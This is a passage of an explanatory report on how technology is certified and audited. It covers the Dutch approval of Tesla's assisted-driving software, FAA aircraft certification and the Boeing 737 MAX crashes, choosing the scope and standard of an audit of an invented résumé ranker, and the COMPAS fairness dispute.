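ETSC put nine questions to RDW six days after the approval. It asked how hands-free driving affected reaction times, whether the system could tell that a driver was holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would grow to trust the software too much over weeks or months. It noted that American investigators had just found that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes. An auditor of the invented ranker would face a similar problem if the vendor argued that a recruiter always makes the final decision. The auditor would have to find out how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and whether they do so in the right cases.

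### The dispute over the safety statistics

RDW had said in April that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety". ETSC objected that research had found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking. RDW's claim went further than the law required. To grant the exemption, RDW needed evidence only that FSD was as safe as the existing rules demand, not that it would make the roads safer.

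In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators its own safety figures, which independent researchers considered misleading (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*).

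RDW defended the approval most fully in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It said its staff had carried out more than 1,000 test runs, and that testing had taken more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. The assessment also drew on 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD. RDW also said it had checked that Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and that its data experts had reviewed the statistical analysis.

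Reuters returned to the statistics in October, in an investigation that Claims Journal reprinted as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Tesla had sent regulators across Europe a comparison between FSD cars driven by its own professional drivers and all Teslas driven by ordinary owners there. The FSD cars had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare their crash rate with that of the owners' cars, which had covered hundreds of millions. As substitutes for crashes, Tesla counted events such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and failure to indicate.

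Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed this study for Reuters, and all seven concluded that it gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. They accepted that hard braking can indicate danger but considered honking and indicator use poor measures. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about the research.

RDW's checks don't fully answer this criticism. Even if its staff confirmed that every hard stop in Tesla's records happened, comparing professional drivers with ordinary owners is still unfair if the professionals brake more gently anyway. RDW describes a similar comparison, between test vehicles with FSD and recent Teslas without it. RDW's own tests support the approval better because they don't depend on Tesla's figures. However, outsiders can't judge those tests, because RDW treats much of what it learns from a maker as commercially sensitive. Kirkham and Mannes (2026),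 in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, reported that Tesla had pressed regulators to withhold the safety data.

RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD available and without any relevant incidents. This is reassuring about common faults but says little about deaths. Roughly five people die on Dutch roads for every billion kilometres that vehicles travel, so at the ordinary rate one would expect about 0.12 deaths in 24 million kilometres:

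24 million ÷ 1,000 million × 5 = 0.12

A system several times as dangerous as an ordinary driver would therefore most likely have caused no deaths either. By a statistical rule of thumb, after zero events in *n* kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is one death per 8 million kilometres, or 25 times the ordinary rate. The Dutch record alone can't rule out a rate that high, though nobody believes FSD is that dangerous. But RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, so the evidence will accumulate.

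### Pressure and the €365,000 bill

The October investigation drew on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, summarised the emails with the Dutch regulator, RDW. In November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether vehicle tests began that month.

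In Europe the maker pays for the authority's work as well as the laboratory's. In April 2025 RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months. Tesla called this an "extremely high cost" and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account of every employee's time. It also objected to paying for five RDW staff to visit its factory near Berlin. A week after Tesla complained about the bill, an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how the regulator might reduce its effort.

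Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to witness the tests, and RDW offered to watch some of them remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about how it sends software updates to cars, an RDW employee replied that the regulator did not want to go too deep into technical details and did not question Tesla's process. In November 2025 Tesla made its case publicly in a post on X that named RDW. RDW answered that the two had agreed a schedule for Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, and that it could not yet say whether they would meet it.

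Five experts on the regulation of autonomous vehicles read the exchanges for Reuters and were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW declined to comment on the emails but told Reuters that it assesses every maker's systems objectively and independently, and that contact with the maker is a routine part of an assessment.

RDW has a point, since nobody can assess a complicated system without talking to the people who built it, and an applicant may reasonably query a bill. The published emails do not show that RDW left out a test it needed, but they do show Tesla bargaining over how closely RDW would examine its system, and RDW conceding some points. The most troubling concession is the reply about software updates, because Tesla's next update replaces the version that RDW approved.

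### How the speed margin fell from 50% to 10%

The version that RDW approved in April let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Where the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, that allows 75. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so the car has 2.25 times as much energy in a crash at 75 as in one at 50.

According to Traficom, Tesla gave two reasons for the setting. The software sometimes misjudges the speed limit, so the car might travel too slowly for the road. A car that kept strictly to the limit could also disrupt traffic if everyone else was speeding. Traficom accepted that drivers need some flexibility, but noted that the setting also made deliberate speeding possible and that speeding is already very common in Finland.

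Other governments had doubts from the start. Emails reported in Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (May 2026) showed that several regulators were markedly sceptical of the system and its supposed benefits. Claims Journal (2026) quoted a Swedish official who understood that Sweden would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function, though the agency that casts Sweden's vote had not yet settled its position. Estonia and Denmark still recognised the approval. Estonia did so, according to Just Auto, because the driver remains responsible, and Denmark's road authority took the same view of speeding.

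The larger countries had more influence. In October the German transport ministry announced an agreement with Tesla that limited the margin over the speed limit to 10% and required a new name for the product (Herger 2026, *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon*). Tesla then asked RDW to approve the lower margin, and RDW did so on 3 November (Afonso 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The product was renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. A car can now drive at up to 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, where it has 21% more kinetic energy than at the limit. The margin resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car.

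RDW concluded that these changes did not adversely affect how the system worked and that it did not need to amend the approval, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026). *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that on 16 November RDW approved further restrictions, including a requirement to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres an hour.

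The Dutch authority had tested the car for eighteen months and accepted a 50% margin, but governments that had mostly just read its file got the margin cut. They could do this because the exemption for new technology gives each of them a vote. Under ordinary type approval, they would have had to admit the car as the Netherlands approved it. The margin is a setting outside the learned system, as is the cut-off score that an employer chooses in the invented ranker. An audit of the ranker that took the cut-off as given could miss the choice that causes most of the harm.

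The member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026. Authorisation needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that twelve countries had recognised the Dutch approval by early December, and that the European Commission still wanted technical changes before authorisation. France had been among the strongest critics and had planned its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister announced that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads.

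If the countries reject the system, the Dutch approval and the national ones based on it lapse after six months. If they authorise it, the Commission must start adapting the general rules to the new technology, which other makers can then use too. Traficom expects the adaptation to take about two years. ETSC complains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that a closed committee voting on one company's product will in effect set policy for the whole industry, and that outsiders have no formal way to see the evidence or comment on it.

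## How aircraft are certified, and what the Boeing 737 MAX showed

The Dutch authority spent eighteen months on Tesla's driving software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) typically takes five to eight years to approve an aircraft. It agrees with the maker in advance how the maker will show that the aircraft meets each requirement. Airline flying has become extremely safe under this process. But the FAA also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months of each other because of software that the FAA had not properly understood.

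### From application to type certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) sets out seven phases of certification. The process starts when a maker briefs the agency on a proposed design and applies for a type certificate. The FAA assigns a project manager and makes a first estimate of the risks.

The FAA and the applicant then settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. Normally these are the rules in force on the date of application. If the design has a feature the rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes a special condition, a binding rule for that design alone. It can also grant exemptions, or accept a different safety measure that works as well as the one a rule requires.

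The maker next proposes certification plans, which set out how it will show compliance with each rule, such as by a calculation, a laboratory test, a simulation or a flight. The FAA decides whether each method is sound. The 737 MAX had 93 of these plans. An auditor and the vendor of the invented résumé ranker could likewise agree, before any test, on how to compare men's and women's selection rates and how many applicants they need. Neither side could then choose the method that gave the result it wanted.

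The maker's engineers carry out the analysis and the ground tests, and inspectors confirm that each test article matches the drawings. The maker flies the aircraft first, and then FAA pilots fly it to verify the maker's data and judge how it handles. Finally, the maker certifies in writing that the design meets every rule on the list, a board confirms that nothing is outstanding, and the FAA issues the type certificate.

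By law, the applicant must show compliance and the FAA must find compliance, which means reaching its own conclusion that the evidence is good enough. Much of the argument about the 737 MAX concerns who made that finding.

### Separate certificates for the design, the factory and each aircraft

A type certificate covers only the design. To build copies, a maker also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA audits the factory's quality controls. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, tied to its serial number, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Airlines, pilots and mechanics need their own approvals.

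This division would suit the invented ranker better than a single certificate. A type certificate would cover the vendor's program, and a production certificate would cover the vendor's procedure for releasing updates. Something like an airworthiness certificate would cover each of the 400 deployments. An employer might also need an operator's certificate, because even a sound program can cause harm when recruiters use it carelessly.

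The 737 MAX shows that approving a design doesn't guarantee that the aircraft built from it will match it. The approved design included an alert to warn pilots of disagreement between the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The alert didn't work on most of the aircraft, and Boeing knowingly kept delivering them. Finding the fault required comparing the software with the approved description, because most copies of the software had the same fault and comparing them with each other would not have exposed it.

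### How the severity of a failure sets the rigour

Engineers list the ways in which each function of an aircraft could fail and put each failure in a class according to its worst likely effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the maker must develop any software involved:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
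| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew may not cope | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The rules require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", and regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once in every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators didn't want new designs to do worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance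 equally:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The 100 is a round number chosen without a count. Since no maker can fly a prototype for a billion hours, engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and how the parts work together. Critical functions usually need backups, because a single sensor or valve is rarely reliable enough.

The amount of testing therefore depends on the severity class, which the maker proposes, often based on what it expects people to do. A failure that would otherwise destroy an aircraft may be classed as less than catastrophic if a pilot can be relied on to correct it. The vendor of the invented ranker could similarly argue that a wrongful rejection is minor because a recruiter will notice it. An auditor who accepted that argument without evidence would do too little testing.

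### Software levels, and why learned models don't fit them

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't give it a failure rate as they can a pump. A faulty program will repeat its mistake whenever the same circumstances recur. Aviation authorities therefore examine both the finished software and how the maker developed it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has 71 objectives for level A software, 26 for level D and none for level E. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must verify more of the work.

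Developers who follow DO-178C start from written requirements for the system. They break these down into detailed requirements, write code for each one, and test the code against them. A reviewer must be able to trace any requirement to its code and any line of code back to the reason for it.

Testing is strictest at level A. If a program moves the tail only when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high, the tests must show that each of these conditions can by itself change the outcome. But a program can pass every such test and still be dangerous if its requirements are wrong. The tests would not reveal, for example, that it was unwise to rely on one sensor to determine whether the nose was too high.

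Reviewers cannot trace a learned model's requirements to particular lines of code. Suppose the invented ranker must not mark applicants down for a career break. In hand-written software, a reviewer could find the lines that deal with gaps in employment. In a learned model, the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the effect of a career break comes from the combined values of perhaps millions of weights, which are numbers that the training process set. No reviewer can identify which weights carry out the requirement. Reviewers also learn little from measuring how much of the code the tests have run, because a single résumé may run nearly all of it.

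The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a substitute called learning assurance. Developers must define the conditions in which a model will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They must test the model on data not used to train it, and then check that the installed version behaves like the tested one. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation, which ran until February 2026, on its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposals cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more autonomous systems for later.

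Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. After about six years of work, it was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Auditors of learned models can borrow ideas from aviation, but aviation has no method for these models that has been proven by decades of use, as DO-178C and its predecessors have been.

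### Why the maker's employees do the regulator's work

Since 1958 Congress has allowed the FAA to appoint people outside the agency, called designees, to examine and approve things on its behalf. Some are independent consultants, and others work for the company whose product they check. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), a review of the FAA's aircraft certification process, gives figures of about 7,500 designees and about 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service.

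Boeing has an Organization Designation Authorization, under which it runs a unit of such employees. The unit had 1,399 members when the Special Committee reported. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, or about one for every thirty members of Boeing's unit. The unit's checks are first-party checks, as the first section uses the term, but its members also owe a legal duty to the regulator.

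The Special Committee, five aviation and safety experts whom the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes, gave two main reasons for delegation. The first was that engineers who work on new technology every day know it better than officials who left industry years ago. The second was the FAA's workload. Between 2013 and 2017 the agency issued more than 4,000 certificates for modifications and more than 10,000 approvals for parts. If its own staff handled every routine item, new designs would be delayed, including ones that make flying safer. Canada and the European Union also delegate.

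The FAA had been moving towards more delegation. A 2017 guide by the FAA and industry described a transition to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in applicants' compliance work. In 2018 Congress told the agency to make progress towards using delegation fully.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes and classed aviation as one in which public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. This fairly describes who holds the authority, but the staff numbers suggest that public bodies do less of the work than the classification implies.

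Designees may not approve new or unproven technology, exemptions or special conditions. The FAA decides how much of everything else to keep for itself, based on risk. It initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans for the 737 MAX and delegated more of them as it became comfortable with the design. Its early decisions depended heavily on what Boeing told it, so Boeing could expect less scrutiny if it presented a new function as a small change to an old one.

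### The software that Boeing changed

The FAA approved the first 737 in 1967. It approved the MAX as an amended version of that aircraft, so its review concentrated on what had changed. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training.

The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor reported too steep an angle of attack while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS automatically turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

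The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records for it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. They warned in their minutes that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's designees, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed with the plan.

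Boeing designed MCAS for rare, tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 two senior managers approved a stronger version. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, compared with 0.6 before. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

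The timing of the pilots' response was the most important assumption in the safety analysis. The FAA had convened experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the approval of the flight controls. Their findings, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), explain the calculation. Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it by about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily correct:

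0.27 × 4 = 1.08

A pilot who took ten seconds would have faced the full 2.5 degrees. The reviewers found no study to support the four-second figure, which came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The three-second part of it dated from the 1960s. A NASA experiment had found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected something to happen.

The reviewers also questioned the arithmetic of the failure rate. Boeing classed one MCAS failure as hazardous, so it could happen at most once in 10 million hours. To reach that figure, Boeing counted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system itself then had to be only reliable enough to fail once in 10,000 hours:

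1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The reviewers thought that the FAA had meant the one-in-a-thousand figure to help engineers choose flight tests, and that engineers should not have used it to relax a reliability target.

FAA and Boeing pilots flew the aircraft with MCAS working and with MCAS inoperative, but neither test would show how a crew coped when MCAS activated when it should not have. Boeing and the FAA expected a false activation to look like a runaway stabiliser, which pilots already had a checklist for.

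### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a nearly new 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain didn't write in the maintenance log that they had cut the power.

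The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots pulled it up amid confusing alarms. After 13 minutes the aircraft hit the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after it left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346.

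Some people blamed the crews and the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the log entry left out the one fact the next crew needed, but both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. The flight that survived needed the help of a third pilot with nothing else to do, although it is often cited as proof that a competent crew could cope. Two pilots who had never heard of MCAS were in a much worse position, and the safety analysis assumed that they would respond within four seconds.

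### What the FAA and Congress changed

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. For this approval, the FAA itself judged whether the design changes complied with regulations, HSToday reported, citing a 2023 follow-up by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

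In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Aircraft makers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates certification of that feature. It also approves each member of a company's delegated unit, and a company that interferes with them faces penalties. The law protects aircraft makers' employees who report safety problems, and requires makers to have formal safety management systems.

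Later reviews found that the changes were real but incomplete. The Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was re-examining the MAX. The FAA was supposed to be independently testing the assumption about reaction times that had failed.

In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. Two were still open in June 2026. One was to update the rule on modified aircraft to deal with new technology in old designs. The other concerned written procedures for the FAA group that evaluates aircraft from the pilot's point of view, including records of its approvals and test flights.

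In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members but had not eliminated them. A month earlier, a plug covering an unused doorway had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, killing nobody, because workers at the factory had not replaced four bolts. The approved design included the bolts, so the failure was in production, and better scrutiny of the design during type certification would not have prevented it.

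In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them for some aircraft, so the agency evidently still considers delegation workable. No crash like the two MCAS crashes has occurred since the reforms, but such crashes were already very rare, so their absence is weak evidence that the reforms worked.

### Was delegation the fault?

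The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed delegation. Its staff documented four instances in which Boeing's designees failed to represent the FAA's interests. One designee asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a designee raised concerns about repeated MCAS activations, which later contributed to both crashes, but didn't pass those concerns to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the designees who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Not all of the failures to inform the FAA broke its rules, which suggests that the rules were part of the problem.

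The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded instead that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is properly engaged. Its chairman was Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB who later co-wrote the 2021 proposal for independent AI audits. The reviewers found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and too few experienced specialists, and that Boeing had not updated all the certification documents when the design changed. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

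The Special Committee defended delegation most strongly and warned against dismantling it. Its view deserves less weight than those of the other reviews, because its members didn't investigate the accidents or evaluate the aircraft's technical assumptions. It pointed out that deaths per 100 million passengers on American airlines had fallen from 80.9 in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. But 1996 was an exceptionally bad year, with the ValuJet and TWA 800 disasters, and the figures leave out both MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines.

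The FAA kept responsibility for approving the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before delegating it. Its own engineers didn't recognise the danger in that time, which counts against blaming delegation alone. They were working from Boeing's description. A government engineer could easily have missed MCAS in Boeing's application, which identified 12 significant changes to the aircraft and, according to the Special Committee, included MCAS under "system revisions".

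The House staff also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Ending delegation would leave those managers in place, because they work for the FAA itself.

Better supervision is not a complete answer either. Some of the people who had the missing information were designees, who were also Boeing employees and might fear for their careers. An office of 47 people could not question 1,399 designees closely. Department of Transportation OIG (2020) recorded that while the certification was still under way, Boeing, the FAA and the inspector general were all already identifying problems that may have affected it.

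The evidence suggests that the second reading better explains how the FAA missed MCAS, and that the first better explains why nobody corrected the mistake. The FAA lacked two safeguards that delegation needed: a firm duty on designees to report doubts directly to the agency, and enough expert staff to act on them. For the invented ranker, the equivalent of the 2015 question might be an email from one of the vendor's engineers asking what happens when the software misreads the dates on a résumé. An outside auditor would probably never see that email unless the vendor had to disclose it, but could still give the ranker résumés whose dates it misreads and see whom it rejects.

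## Deciding what is audited and against what standard

Before the FAA examines an aircraft, it settles with the maker which design is under review and which rules that design must meet. Anyone who commissions an audit of a decision algorithm must make the same two choices, usually without rules already written by an agency. If either choice is poor, a careful auditor can still reach a verdict on the wrong thing.

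### The model, the product, the deployment or the company

In the invented résumé ranker, a parser turns each résumé into data such as job titles and dates, a learned model scores the data, and other software sorts the applicants by score. Each employer then adds its own criteria and cut-off. An auditor could examine the model alone, the vendor's complete product, one employer's deployment, or the way the vendor runs its business.

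A model that many products share resembles an approved type of part, such as a headlamp, because an auditor can test it once for everyone who builds on it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports such a test on 14 large language models, using paired résumés, as economists do to measure discrimination by employers. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, but the bias reversed direction in later generations, so a certificate for the 2023 model would have been a poor guide to its successors. An audit of the model alone would also miss any fault in the ranker's parser, because the auditor would give the model clean data.

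An audit of the complete product is closer to the approval of a whole car. The auditor submits ordinary résumés and looks at the ranked list, so parser errors such as garbled dates may show up, though this can depend on the employer's settings. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to one hospital for nursing jobs, all with six years' experience. Thirty of the women and five of the men worked part-time for two of those years, and the parser drops part-time jobs, so the ranker credits these 35 people with only four years. If the hospital sets its cut-off at five years, 70 women and 95 men get through. If it sets the cut-off at four, all 200 get through, and an auditor who tested the product with that setting would see no difference between the sexes in pass rates.

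Each part of this system could pass its own test. The parser drops men's and women's part-time jobs alike, the model counts years the same way for everyone, and the hospital applies one cut-off to all. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) describe this as a general problem with hiring software. They add that the cause of bias is hard for either side to find because the employer cannot inspect the vendor's algorithm and the vendor sees little of how employers use it.

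A deployment is like a single bridge. Only an audit of the hospital's deployment would reliably catch this fault. The auditor would use the hospital's own settings and applicants, and could watch what its recruiters do with the list. But the result would apply only to that hospital, and it could go out of date even if nobody changed the software. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a system that treats groups acceptably with 1,000 applications a month but not with 10,000 during a hiring surge.

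An audit of the vendor's practices corresponds to a production certificate. The auditor would check whether the vendor tests every monthly release for bias, records the results and follows up complaints. The auditor could discover that the vendor skipped its tests in a busy month, or that an engineer had warned about part-time jobs, but would not establish how the ranker treats people. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a method for rating both process and outcomes, and tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. They need to assess both because they assume, without trying to demonstrate it, that good processes lead to better systems.

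*Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes separate audits of a provider's governance, its model and each application, and argues that these audits give effective assurance only when somebody coordinates them. Brundage and colleagues argue that the company as a whole is the most important thing to audit. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the overall risk. For example, the auditor may have seen only the best-behaved of a company's many models, or a configuration that customers don't use.

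Their argument is strong for a developer that runs powerful unreleased models on its own premises, but weaker for the invented vendor, because the harm occurs at the employers. A sensible audit of the ranker would cover the complete product and named deployments, with a limited check on how the vendor tests its releases.

### What the research literature offers

Anyone who wants to audit such a combination will find few worked examples. For their August review, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) started from 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with other systems or with their surroundings. About two-thirds of the 58 set out a concept or proposal instead of applying an existing method (65.5% in the results, "over 66%" in the discussion). At most two documents (fewer than 5%) cited an established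 standard or certification, and over half named no explicit auditor role.

Davis and colleagues compare AI audits with those in aerospace, where audits of how components fit together date from the 1960s. In aerospace, an independent auditor follows a recognised standard and tests at the level where the fault would occur. Nearly three-quarters of the audits in the AI literature took an internal approach. One audit of software for detecting skin cancer was presented as covering whole systems but measured only the models.

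The review covers mostly academic work, found through database searches in November 2024. Commercial auditors may do better than these figures, but they seldom publish enough for anyone to tell.

### Requirements from outside the company

An auditor also needs a standard that the audited firm did not write for itself. The German Marshall Fund cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the period it covered. Assessments of this kind compare a firm with its own goals rather than with an outside standard.

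*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* calls for published criteria, each precise enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. "The ranker must be fair to women" is too vague to meet this requirement, while a minimum ratio of women's to men's selection rates is precise enough, but someone must choose that measure over other definitions of fairness.

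The comparison with bridges and aircraft is weakest when it comes to choosing a standard. Everyone agrees that a collapsed bridge has failed, but two competent auditors can agree on every figure about an algorithm and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is fair, because they define fairness differently.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and whose secrecy defendants have challenged in court. It runs from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 or more as higher risk. Its results for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants were:

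| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share labelled higher risk among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share labelled low risk among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share arrested again among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

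ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased, because black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who were not arrested again to have the higher-risk label. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued for predictive parity, meaning that the label should be right about equally often for both groups, as it roughly was.

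Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation connects the two sides' figures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate, all for one group. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend, and the score correctly labels 60% of them, or 300. Those 300 make up 60% of everyone with the label, so another 200 people have it wrongly. They come from the 500 who did not reoffend, which gives a false positive rate of 40%:

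0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

In the second group the base rate is 30%. The score correctly labels 180 of the 300 who reoffend and wrongly labels 120 of the 700 who don't, or 17%:

0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17

Nobody can adjust the score to remove this gap while the other two measures stay equal. A designer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40% as well, but then the label would be wrong for 280 of the people given it and right for 180, so it would be correct only 39% of the time.

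In the Broward figures, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, that difference alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the base rates explain most, but not all, of the gap.

The gap does harm whatever its cause. Chouldechova works out how it affects punishment when a higher-risk label brings a longer sentence. If the label added 12 months, then on the Broward figures black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve on average about 2.6 months longer than white defendants who also would not be. The base rate is also open to dispute because it counts arrests, and heavier policing of one group could raise its rate.

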